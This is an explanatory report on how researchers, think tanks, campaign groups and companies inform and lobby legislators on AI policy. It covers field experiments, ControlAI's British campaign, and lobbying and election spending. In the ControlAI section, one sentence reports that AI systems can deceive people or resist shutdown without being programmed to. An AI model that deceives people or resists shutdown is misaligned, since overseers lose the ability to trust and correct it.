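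Italy passed a general AI law in September 2025. It began as a government bill, which the Senate approved in March and parliament later amended. Much of the law delegates power to the government to write detailed rules and carry out the EU AI Act. A separate proposal in the Chamber of Deputies would create a parliamentary committee to monitor AI's effects on the economy, society and citizens' rights.

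The Inter-Parliamentary Union's entries show what other national parliaments still decide:

- Who enforces the Act: Finland's government proposed an independent supervisor and a board that could impose fines. Germany's Federal Council asked for a single national system of supervision.
- Which abuses are crimes: Latvia banned deepfakes intended to influence elections, and Cyprus banned sharing AI imitations of people without their consent.
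- How the state itself uses AI: Dutch members asked ministries to report on their progress in registering high-risk algorithms.
- What the state supports: Latvia founded a national AI centre, and Lithuania set up a "sandbox" where companies can test AI under supervision.

Members of the Danish parliament voted down a resolution to build a Danish language model, but according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the idea still influenced a group of companies and organisations that later formed a consortium.

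National parliaments have very little control over the EU's rules for frontier AI. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Korean threshold. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission supervises these developers and can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. A member of the French or Polish parliament who wants a stricter threshold has to persuade the national government to argue for one in Brussels.

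Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the EU AI Act, wants national authorities to interpret it in the same way, to avoid the confusion that followed the EU's data protection law. Voss also thinks that legislators are too slow for AI and should produce solutions within three months, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #17 AI Regulation Insights From Parliaments* (2025). Japan's parliament passed a law with few duties at about that pace, while the EU took more than three years to negotiate much stricter ones. Rodrigo Goñi Romero, a legislator from Uruguay, told the same forum that a small country does better to go slowly and learn from larger ones.

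The EU AI Act excludes military and national security uses, as does South Korea's AI law. Each national parliament can still decide how its armed forces and intelligence agencies may use AI, and can fund experts to test the systems those bodies buy.

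## Experiments on informing legislators

When ministers change policy after a debate, other events could usually explain the change too. In a field experiment, researchers avoid this problem by randomly choosing which people receive some information during their normal work, so that those who receive it and those who don't differ only by chance. If the two groups then behave more differently than chance would explain, the information was probably the cause.

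Researchers have run experiments that gave information to US state legislators, members of Congress and Brazilian mayors. One of these experiments, run a year before ChatGPT appeared, was about AI. It measured whether legislators' offices showed interest, but not whether the legislators changed their minds.

### Emailing legislators about AI

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office randomly received one of three kinds of content:

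- A story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition, or the growing competition between the United States and China.
- Expert information, in the form of neutral facts about AI with fact sheets.
- Background on the think tank and a link to its website, which served as the control.

Each of the three kinds of email came in two versions, one framed around economic and technological competition and the other around ethics and social effects. The researchers also invited legislators to a webinar in December 2021. They recorded clicks on the links and on the registration page, and who attended.

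Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control, and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff found the two framings equally effective in both parties. Offices were more responsive in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. This is a problem for think tanks, because the legislatures with the least expertise of their own were also the hardest to reach.

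The control email may make the other two look more effective than they were. It linked to an organisation's website, and a busy aide may be more inclined to open a story or a fact sheet than a website, whatever the subject.

### What a 28% gain means in offices

Schiff and Schiff's abstract gives only relative gains. The number of offices behind them depends on how many engage with a plain email:

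extra offices = *n* × *b* × *g*

Here *n* is the number of offices emailed, *b* is the share that would engage with the control email, and *g* is the relative gain (0.28 or 0.34).

Another trial from 2021, reported in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, gives a rough idea of *b*. It involved emails about behavioural health sent to 6,509 state legislators. In the control group, 18.5% viewed the first email, 2.9% clicked a link and 0.2% asked for a consultation. The table applies those rates to the AI experiment, assuming that a third of the 7,300 offices received each kind of content. The results are illustrative and don't come from Schiff and Schiff's own counts.

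| If the control rate were | Offices engaged by background | By expert information | By a story | Story emails per extra office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.5% (like viewing) | 450 | 576 | 603 | 16 |
| 2.9% (like clicking) | 71 | 90 | 95 | 101 |
| 0.2% (like asking for advice) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1,471 |

Judging by click rates, sending all 7,300 offices a story instead of background information would engage about 72 more of them, or 1%, so "34% more engagement" makes the change sound much larger than it probably was. Sending stories could still be worthwhile, since an email costs almost nothing and one interested committee chair may matter more than fifty other members.

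The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In the health trial, 22.8% of legislators viewed one version of the first email and 14.9% viewed another, but the click rates were nearly the same, at 3.3% and 3.2%. A group that tracked only views would have concluded that one message was much better.

Legislators reply more readily to people who seem to be constituents. Blackwood (2023), in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*, describes a Cornell University experiment that sent more than 32,000 messages to about 7,000 state legislators. The legislators replied to 17.3% of the messages written by people and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Because the gap is so small, anyone could imitate public concern with little effort. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes an earlier attempt to sway the US government with 21.7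 million comments, which officials detected because only 6% were unique. Language models remove that clue because they can word each comment differently. Legislators' offices may respond by trusting all unsolicited mail less, including honest mail from researchers.

### Stories compared with expert information

The difference between 34% and 28% means that stories engaged only about 5% more offices than expert information did, and in every row of the table chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. The experiment is good evidence that a technical subject doesn't require a technical introduction, but not that stories work better than expert information.

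A click also doesn't show agreement. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021) found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for public investment in childcare. The two findings are compatible, because a legislator can open a story out of curiosity and come away less convinced. A campaign that chose its messages by counting clicks would not detect this loss of support.

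None of the emails about AI dealt with loss of control or catastrophic misuse. Williams was a real person whom the police had already arrested, whereas a story about a future catastrophe has to be imaginary. An experiment on climate change suggests that imaginary stories may achieve little. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), researchers gave some of 1,654 participants an AI-written letter from a person or child living in the future, and others a factual climate report. The letter from a future person changed average support for climate policy by −0.01 on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.18). The letter from a child did no better, and neither letter clearly increased willingness to donate to a reforestation charity.

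The participants were not legislators, and the factual report may itself have been persuasive. Still, the result counts against the common advice to make distant risks vivid. Advocates of AI security can now describe real incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which resemble the Williams story more than a letter from the future does. But a single incident doesn't show a legislator how often such incidents happen. An email could combine a story with evidence on frequency, but Schiff and Schiff did not test this.

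### From attention to support for a bill

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, measured an outcome closer to a vote. He spent the 2015 session of a Southern state legislature as an unpaid intern for its caucus of members interested in veterans' issues. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) explains that he prepared one-page reports on 16 bills about veterans, each covering the problem, the current law, the proposed change and its cost. He then met 76 legislators one at a time and briefed each on four bills picked at random for that person.

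This design produced 1,216 legislator-bill pairs, 304 with a briefing and 912 without. Zelizer could compare what each legislator did about the bills he had discussed with them to what they did about the 12 he hadn't. All 76 legislators agreed to a meeting, and he briefed 74 of them in person.

The outcome was cosponsorship, which means publicly signing on to a colleague's bill. Legislators cosponsored 8.1% of the bills without a briefing and 13.5% with one, a rise of 5.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 9.6 points, so the true effect could be slight or nearly twice the estimate. If the estimate is right, 304 briefings produced about 16 extra cosponsorships. Zelizer told the podcast host Matt Grossmann that it took about 20 briefings to gain one cosponsor (Grossmann 2022, *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*). Each meeting included four briefings, one per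 bill, so that is roughly one cosponsorship for every five meetings.

Zelizer's comparison suggests that the content of the briefings mattered, beyond alerting legislators to bills they had never heard of. The effect was 5.8 points for bills that reached the floor, which everyone would have learned about anyway, and 5.2 points for the others.

One bill contained a serious drafting error, and its briefing was critical of it. Among legislators who didn't hear about the error, 93% voted for the bill. Those who did were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it and 16 points less likely to cosponsor it. This is the study's most encouraging result, because it suggests that members used the information to judge the bill rather than just being polite to the person briefing them. It is also among the weakest, because it rests on one bill that Zelizer singled out afterwards and on about a quarter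 of 76 legislators.

Signatures didn't guarantee success. One popular, easily explained bill would have stopped students in military training from losing a state scholarship because of their extra courses. It did not pass, probably because it would have cost more than $200,000 a year. Only six of the 16 bills reached the floor.

The briefings also worked mainly on legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's bills. Among those with an average record of support, cosponsorship was 5.1% without a briefing and 10.7% with one. The briefings made little difference among those who seldom backed the sponsor. For an AI bill in Congress, this would mean briefings could more easily turn passive sympathisers into public supporters than win over the Republicans whose votes Democrats need to end a filibuster.

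Discussion between members may do better at that. In another of Zelizer's experiments, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed bills its members had picked at random. Support for those bills rose, most of all among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs (2023) point out in *Talking*, a re-analysis of Zelizer's experiments on caucus discussion, that evidence of this kind is rare.

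### How positions spread between colleagues

Most legislators in Zelizer's state shared an office suite with one or two colleagues, usually friends from the same party. Their assistants sat in a common room, where Zelizer also had a desk, and he noticed that they talked all day. He repeated the experiment in 2016 with 16 more bills, this time to measure whether briefing a legislator also influenced a suitemate who hadn't been briefed.

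Combining both years gave 2,080 pairs of a legislator and a bill in shared offices:

| Who received the briefing | Rise in the legislator's cosponsorship |
|---|---|
| The legislator only | 4.5 points |
| The officemate only | 3.5 points |
| Both | 11.8 points |

The indirect effect was 79% as large as the direct one. In the 2022 interview, Zelizer put the ratio at about 60%. Both figures are rough because each effect has a standard error of nearly two points. When both colleagues had a briefing, the rise was larger than the sum of the two effects, so hearing about a bill twice seems to have helped.

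Legislators apparently looked to their colleagues only when they had to make a decision. The indirect effect was 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor and 0.3 for bills that failed in committee. In *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer 2019), direct effects begin around the eighth or ninth week of a 14-week session, and indirect effects on officemates begin between the tenth and the twelfth. An evaluation that stopped a week after the last briefing would have missed the indirect effects. The abstract of Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* also concludes that such influence comes late in the policymaking process.

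This is useful to a small organisation, which can reach more members than it meets. But no legislator in the study shared a suite with a member of the other party, so information that spreads through friendships may stay within one party and widen a partisan divide.

The effect of a briefing may also depend on who gives it. In 2016 an advocate from a veterans' interest group gave some of the briefings. These raised cosponsorship by 0.7 points, compared with 4.4 points for briefings by the caucus's own staffer, according to Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018). The standard errors are 3.6 and 3.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. It should still worry think tanks, since they are also outsiders.

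Evidence from Congress also suggests that colleagues influence how legislators vote, although the study was not randomized. Christian Fong, a political scientist, studied members who joined a committee in the middle of a session, usually because someone had died, resigned or moved. Colleagues who had often cosponsored the new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times in the session, Fong told Grossmann. They already agreed on 73% of votes, so this removed a fair part of their remaining disagreement.

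### Advice that changed bills and policies

The closest randomised evidence on a national legislature comes from Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021). Their 2019 trial on child and family policy recruited 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers. In the treatment group, trial staff asked each office what it needed to know, then matched it with a team of trained researchers, who met the office and could supply factsheets, testimony or comments on a draft bill. Control offices received links to public research.

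During the next six months the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, and 108 of them referred to research. Crowley and colleagues report that 23.3% more treatment offices than control offices introduced at least one bill that referred to research. The treatment didn't make offices more likely to introduce a bill on children and families, so it seems to have changed how they wrote bills they would have introduced anyway.

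It isn't clear whether 23.3% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The other percentages in the paper fit a total of 60 offices out of 92. If the groups were equal in size, a relative increase would mean about six more offices, and a difference in percentage points would mean about eleven. Both are small numbers of offices, but respectable results for a trial of this size.

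Counting references to research is also a lenient measure, because a bill qualified if it cited a study, reported a statistic or only called for more research, and a poor bill can do all three. In a survey, staff in the treatment group valued research for understanding issues 7% more than the control group did. The two groups did not differ detectably in how much they valued it for making specific decisions or for defending positions they already held.

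Researchers in the trial's control group, who got a standard training course, became less involved with policymakers over the period, while the other researchers didn't significantly reduce their involvement. An organisation that wants AI scientists to keep talking to legislators may need to give those scientists continuing help.

Informing Brazilian mayors about research made their municipalities more likely to adopt a policy it supported. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9% came. When the researchers contacted municipal officials 15 to 24 months later, they found that attending had raised the chance that a municipality used such letters by 10 percentage points, from a base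 of 32%.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the 10-point effect of attending implies an effect of about 3.8 points for the invitation itself, or about 33 extra municipalities among the 881. That is still a large effect for a short talk and a printed summary.

But mayors are executives, and their nearest counterparts in AI policy are ministers and agency heads. A mayor can order reminder letters, which are cheap and offend few people, whereas a legislator who wants a licensing system for frontier AI has to win over a committee, two chambers and often a president while companies lobby against it.

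### From state bills to national AI policy

These experiments measured different steps in making and carrying out policy: opening an email, supporting a bill, drafting it and implementing a policy. They involved different people and subjects, so an effect on one step doesn't imply an effect on the next. For example, an office that clicks on a link about AI may be no more likely than any other to cosponsor an AI bill.

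Zelizer's legislature also had part-time members and few staff. He doubts that a one-page report would sway US senators on a subject as familiar as Obamacare. Long-term AI security is probably less familiar than Obamacare but more familiar than veterans' scholarships. It is technical, and many members had said nothing about it by January 2026, so briefings could still inform them. But since the summer's break-ins it has become a national controversy with well-funded companies on one side, and each new briefing now competes with many others. The 2021 email experiment reached legislators when AI was much less familiar, so its gains may not recur.

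Party discipline is another difference. Zelizer studied cosponsorship partly because party leaders interfere with it less than with votes. In the House of Commons, a briefing could convince a government MP that AISI needs legal powers without changing their vote. The MP might instead ask a parliamentary question or press a minister privately, but a trial could count only the questions. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, a randomised trial with state legislators, Scott, Collier and colleagues chose another visible outcome, whether the legislators used research in public statements.

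National legislatures are also small. Suppose that researchers wanted to test a briefing on a single AI bill and expected the same effect as Zelizer's, a rise from 8.1% to 13.5%. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the conventional 5% level. The answer is about 514 in each group, or 1,028 in all. That is more than the 650 members of the Commons or the 535 of Congress, so a trial would need several bills, as Zelizer's had, or several parliaments.

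Conversation between members makes a briefing's effect harder to detect. Zelizer's figures imply that a briefing has an effect of 4.5 points on the legislators who receive it and 3.5 points on their unbriefed officemates. If every unbriefed legislator shared an office with a briefed one, the difference between the two groups would be only one point. In a parliament where members talk to each other often, researchers could therefore conclude that a successful briefing had failed. They can reduce this error by assigning whole offices or groups of friends to the same treatment.

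### Testing whether legislators become more accurate

More support for a bill is a good result only if the bill is good. Schiff and Schiff counted engagement, Zelizer counted signatures and votes, and Crowley and colleagues looked for references to research. None of these measures would show whether a legislator had understood the evidence on AI or been misled by a skilled advocate.

Hjort and colleagues came closest to testing accuracy, in a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors. The officials first estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores. Some then saw the result of a real study, and their estimates moved towards it on average, and moved further when the study was large. The officials showed no general tendency to accept only findings that confirmed their views, although about a quarter didn't change their estimates at all. They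 also gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see the results.

Those officials learned from studies that had already measured the programme's effect. No one has done such a study of losing control of a frontier model, and no one could do one safely. A legislator has to weigh laboratory tests, near misses and disagreements among experts, which is harder than accepting a number from a large trial.

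A trial could still test accuracy on questions that have answers. Researchers could brief a random group of members on an AISI evaluation and later ask everyone what the model had been able to do, how sure the testers were and which powers ministers already had. They could also describe two proposals, one sound and one with a known flaw, and calculate:

gain in judgement = change in support for the sound proposal − change in support for the flawed one

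A briefing that raised support for both kinds of bill by 10 points would score zero. Zelizer's figures would give a score of about 20 points, but they cover only one flawed bill.

A friendly meeting may change a legislator's answers whatever its subject, so the choice of comparison group also matters. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an experiment on science funding with 1,007 American adults that addressed a similar problem. Some participants worked with an AI tool on a personal story about a medical appointment delayed by funding cuts, while others used the same tool to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. In a parliament, the same person could give both groups equally long briefings, with the comparison group's on an unrelated subject.

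## How think tanks, campaign groups and companies reach legislators

Legislators rely on outside groups because they can't study every subject themselves. García Martínez, who leads the campaign group ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that a British MP often has a team of only two to five people.

Campaigners can describe their own work in detail that no outsider could supply, but they have a reason to make it look successful. Lobbying and election records are more reliable about who spent what, but they don't show what the money achieved.

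### From written evidence to whole bills

Groups can help legislators at any stage, from a vague worry about AI to the finished text of a law. Submitting written evidence is the method furthest removed from drafting. Legislators examining a bill may not know what it leaves out, and anyone can send their committee a few pages explaining the gap. PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, did this for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Parliament publishes such evidence, so opponents can answer it.

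Groups that send written advice to policymakers can struggle to get it read. Wagstaff (2026), a computer scientist, reports in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* that the White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan. Wagstaff recommends writing a single page and, if possible, delivering it in person.

At a hearing, legislators can question an expert, which they can't do with a document, and the answers usually go on the public record. But committees choose their own witnesses and can leave out critics. The US House requires outside witnesses to disclose relevant federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but not their private donors.

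A private briefing lets a legislator ask basic questions without an audience. García Martínez found parliamentarians very surprised that AI systems can deceive people or resist shutdown without being programmed to. García Martínez also quotes an American advocate who, in December 2024, met at least five congressional offices that were unaware existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. But the others in the room may not notice what the briefer omits.

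A fellowship puts an expert inside a legislator's office for longer. Wagstaff spent 19 years at NASA before joining Senator Mark Kelly's staff in 2023, through a programme that had recruited six specialists to help Congress with AI. The work included analysing other people's AI bills, meeting companies and training staff.

Wagstaff also drew up a list of ideas for new laws, and Kelly chose which to pursue. One became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which would fund a national campaign to teach people what AI can and can't do. Kelly and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced it in July 2024, about 11 months after Wagstaff arrived. It did not pass, and its supporters reintroduced it in May 2025, combined with another education bill.

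Congressional offices had about 90 openings for the programme's 36 congressional fellows, so they wanted far more technical help than they could get. The risks are that the expertise leaves with the fellow, and that a fellow's past or future employer may have an interest in a bill the fellow works on. Members of Wagstaff's cohort had worked at Google, Microsoft, Meta and an AI governance research centre.

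Groups can influence the law even more directly by drafting amendments. Ministers have government lawyers to draft for them, while other members have much less help. ControlAI worked with Alex Sobel on the "kill switch" amendment, giving him precise wording to propose. Precise wording also carries a risk of drafting errors, such as the misplaced "and" in the amendment's definition of superintelligence.

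Offering legislators a whole bill requires the most trust. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the group wrote a ban on superintelligence for sympathetic members to introduce, with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's founder, Miotti, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group has also shared a draft with congressional offices in both American parties.

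A legislator who accepts a finished bill from an outside group may not be able to explain every power in it, and the group may not have consulted the people the bill would affect. Business groups also help draft laws, as bail insurers did in Idaho.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a strange way to buy votes or change minds. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that lobbyists mainly give these allies research, political intelligence and labour for a goal they already share.

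The argument is that legislators care about more issues than their offices can handle, and influencing policy takes work, such as writing amendments and negotiating with colleagues. Lobbyists specialise in a few issues, and their help lets a legislator do more on those issues without changing what the legislator wants.

Some help from lobbyists replaces work a legislator's office would have done anyway, such as writing a speech. Hall and Deardorff call this a simple grant, and the office can then move its own staff to other subjects. A matching grant benefits legislators only if they also contribute effort. If a lobbyist suggests an amendment, for instance, an aide still has to develop it and find support.

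A simple version of the model shows why this matters. Suppose an office has *E* hours of staff time a week and prefers to spend a share *s* of its total effort on AI. A group then offers either *g* hours of AI work without conditions, or *m* hours for every hour the office itself spends on AI. The increase in AI work is:

simple grant: *s* × *g*

matching grant: *m* × *s* × *E*

With the simple grant, the office counts the group's hours toward its total and moves some of its own staff to other work. With the matching grant, moving staff away would also reduce the group's help, so in this version the office keeps its own hours on AI unchanged. The table uses a 40-hour week, a simple grant of two hours, and a match of half an hour for each hour the office's own staff spend on AI.

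| Office | Own hours on AI before | Extra AI work from the simple grant | Extra AI work from the matching grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild supporter (*s* = 0.1) | 4 | 0.2 hours | 2 hours |
| Strong supporter (*s* = 0.5) | 20 | 1 hour | 10 hours |

The group gives the mild supporter two hours in both cases, but the matching grant produces ten times as much extra AI work. The grant also achieves five times as much with the strong supporter as with the mild one, so the theory predicts that groups will help their strongest allies most. It also predicts that they will favour committee chairs and party leaders, whose time produces more results.

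The theory explains some facts that vote-buying does not. Hall and Deardorff cite a study of farm bills which estimated that interest groups won votes by raising their contributions by only $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990. Those sums are too small to have plausibly bought votes. Legislators also seek advice from think tanks that can offer no money or voters, presumably because the advice helps them do their work.

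But some companies also need to reach legislators who oppose them. According to Lau and colleagues, the AI chipmaker Nvidia looked for Democratic lobbyists after the November 2026 elections, when Democrats were promising to investigate it.

Hall and Miler (2008) apply the theory of lobbying as a legislative subsidy to oversight. Challenging an agency takes a lot of work and brings legislators little reward, so lobbyists help the members who want to do it. A think tank could likewise help members carry out routine checks on AI agencies.

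If lobbying works by helping legislators who already agree with the lobbyists, money can affect policy without changing anyone's mind. If two sides had equally many allies in the legislature but one side had far more lobbyists, that side's allies would get more done.

### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI wants an international ban on superintelligence, and its staff had no contacts in Parliament when they began in autumn 2024. Between September 2024 and February 2026, ControlAI's García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 only to their staff. MPs accounted for 42% of the briefings (about 59, enough to reach one MP in 11), peers for 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for 22%.

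ControlAI asked parliamentarians to support a short statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI and calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Several MPs and staffers who saw it early predicted that nobody would support a statement containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and more than 100 parliamentarians had supported the statement by February 2026.

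García Martínez found the first ten supporters the hardest to win, because they took a greater risk by going first. The next 30 or 40 came steadily as ControlAI gave more briefings. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, and more constituents used ControlAI's email tool to write to their MPs, so each new supporter took less effort to win. This account is plausible, since positions also spread between colleagues in Zelizer's experiments.

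However, the published totals don't show growth continuing to speed up. The group gained a hundred supporters in the 15 months after systematic briefings began, or about seven a month. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports more than 125 by late July 2026, which works out to about five a month since February. Both totals are rounded, and the group may have shifted its effort from the statement to its bill. It may also have been running out of sympathetic legislators.

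A group's own account can't show what would have happened without the group's work. García Martínez acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes and rapid progress in AI also made members more interested during those months. The briefers also improved with practice, which could explain some of the faster growth. ControlAI could make the account more useful by publishing how many members refused a meeting, how many declined to sign after one, and when each supporter joined.

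The number of supporters also overstates agreement on a ban, because the statement doesn't mention one. Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of the threat and "serious and significant investment" in British AI. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back Sobel's ban, and the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That total isn't fully comparable with the number who supported the statement, which was also open to members of the devolved legislatures.

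In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that $50 million a year would give ControlAI a "concrete chance" of securing an international ban within a few years. A reader of a forum post about the plan, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, objected that the post's only support for the 10% was a footnote attributing the probabilities mostly to "gut feeling". The campaign's success in winning signatures is weak evidence for that estimate, because persuading a backbencher to sign a statement is far easier than persuading rival governments to give up a technology.

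### Traces in the official record

Hansard provides a partial check on ControlAI's account, since it shows that the group helped some peers but not how much. Lord Hunt opened the Lords debate of 29 January 2026 by thanking the group "for the support it is giving me", according to Parallel Parliament. Baroness Foster, who sits with no party, thanked it in the same debate.

More than one group can claim credit for the same event. PauseAI UK says it helped to organise the Commons debate of December 2025, and ControlAI counts the debate as a sign of its own campaign's progress. Iqbal Mohamed began his opening speech in the debate by thanking people who had helped him (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

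Shared wording is more specific evidence than thanks:

| ControlAI's wording | Parliamentarians' wording |
|---|---|
| AI that can "compromise national security" and "upend international stability" (kill switch amendment) | "compromising our national security and upending international stability" (Foster, speech) |
| "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" (campaign statement) | "binding regulations on the most powerful AI" (Sobel, article) |
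| A prohibition on superintelligence "for the foreseeable future" (García Martínez) | "prohibition on ASI for the foreseeable future" (Hunt, article) |
| "development, deployment, and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" (draft bill) | "development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" (bill in Parliament) |

The last match is the strongest because ControlAI published the draft and promised that supporters would introduce it, and Mondaq quotes the same words from the bill that Sobel introduced. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* also names ControlAI as the drafter.

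The other phrases are weaker evidence of influence. Sobel was openly describing ControlAI's campaign in the PoliticsHome article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, so he had good reason to use its terms. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, was partly describing a public letter that many other people and organisations supported. Foster's phrase, in a speech published on Parallel Parliament, is distinctive enough to suggest a ControlAI briefing, but she may already have held that view.

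This evidence fits the subsidy theory quite well. ControlAI gave willing members facts, phrases and legal text, which let them do more than they could have alone. The 140 introductory briefings fit it less well, because the theory predicts that lobbyists will seldom approach uncommitted legislators. On a new subject, though, a group doesn't yet know who its allies are and can use briefings to find them.

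ControlAI's influence on the government is much harder to find, since ministers rejected both the kill switch and the ban.

### Groups with other aims

A campaign group can concentrate on one demand, while a think tank often examines other people's plans. In October 2026, for example, the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the government's plans on AI incidents for lacking a timetable. This gave legislators an obvious question for the minister that didn't require them to take a position on superintelligence.

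The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank on extreme risks, has worked on narrower gaps in government. In 2024 it proposed a national system for reporting AI incidents, about two years before ministers promised amendments on the subject. The system would require much less of the government than a ban, and the summer's break-ins made it more urgent. The timing alone doesn't show how much the think tank influenced ministers and how much the break-ins did.

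Some in business also support binding rules. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of American business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reports, AI liability rules and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

Build American AI, a nonprofit backed by the technology industry, opposes state AI laws and has urged Congress to adopt a White House plan to override them, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*.

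Groups that oppose a law have an easier task than groups that want one, because they need to win at only one stage. Suppose a bill must pass five independent stages, with an 80% chance of surviving each. Its overall chance is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Opponents who halve its chance at any one stage cut the overall chance to 16%, while supporters who make one stage certain raise it only to 41%.

### Company lobbyists

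*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) counted 3,570 people who lobbied the US government on AI in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the total when each lobbyist is counted once per client. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

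Tanglis and O'Grady wrote the study for Public Citizen, which campaigns for AI regulation. They searched lobbying reports for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "data centers" and "autonomous vehicles". The search therefore gives a lobbyist who raised AI once the same weight as one who worked on nothing else, and misses one who described data centres as "energy infrastructure". The study found 1,024 organisations with AI lobbyists, but OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, found 774, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major*.

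Public Citizen blames this surge in lobbyists for the lack of federal rules, but the count can't establish that because it doesn't show what the lobbyists asked for. Many worked for hospitals, banks and manufacturers with little interest in frontier AI, and some AI companies want a federal law.

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.79 million, less than the $7.5 million in the headline. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, because Nvidia reports its spending under tax law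 and the other two use the definition in the lobbying law.

Adding the half-year figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) gives nine-month totals of $5.64 million for Anthropic and $3.75 million for OpenAI. Both are far below the yearly budget ControlAI is seeking, although the companies also spend on elections, publicity and trade groups.

### Election money on both sides

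Two networks led the AI industry's spending on the 2026 congressional elections. Both include super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* with fundraising totals from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

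| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter AI regulation |
| Known backers | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others |
| Money raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Election spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
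| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports a CNBC count of about $78.5 million for all such groups, which is lower than these spending totals. CNBC counted only spending on federal candidates up to 20 October. About 74% of that money went to primaries, where fewer people vote.

The win rates are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won without its help. By late October, only 5% of the two biggest networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

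The most expensive direct contest was a New York primary. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost by 39% to 35%, but one race is not enough to establish whether either campaign changed the result. OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the campaign against Bores that Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation.

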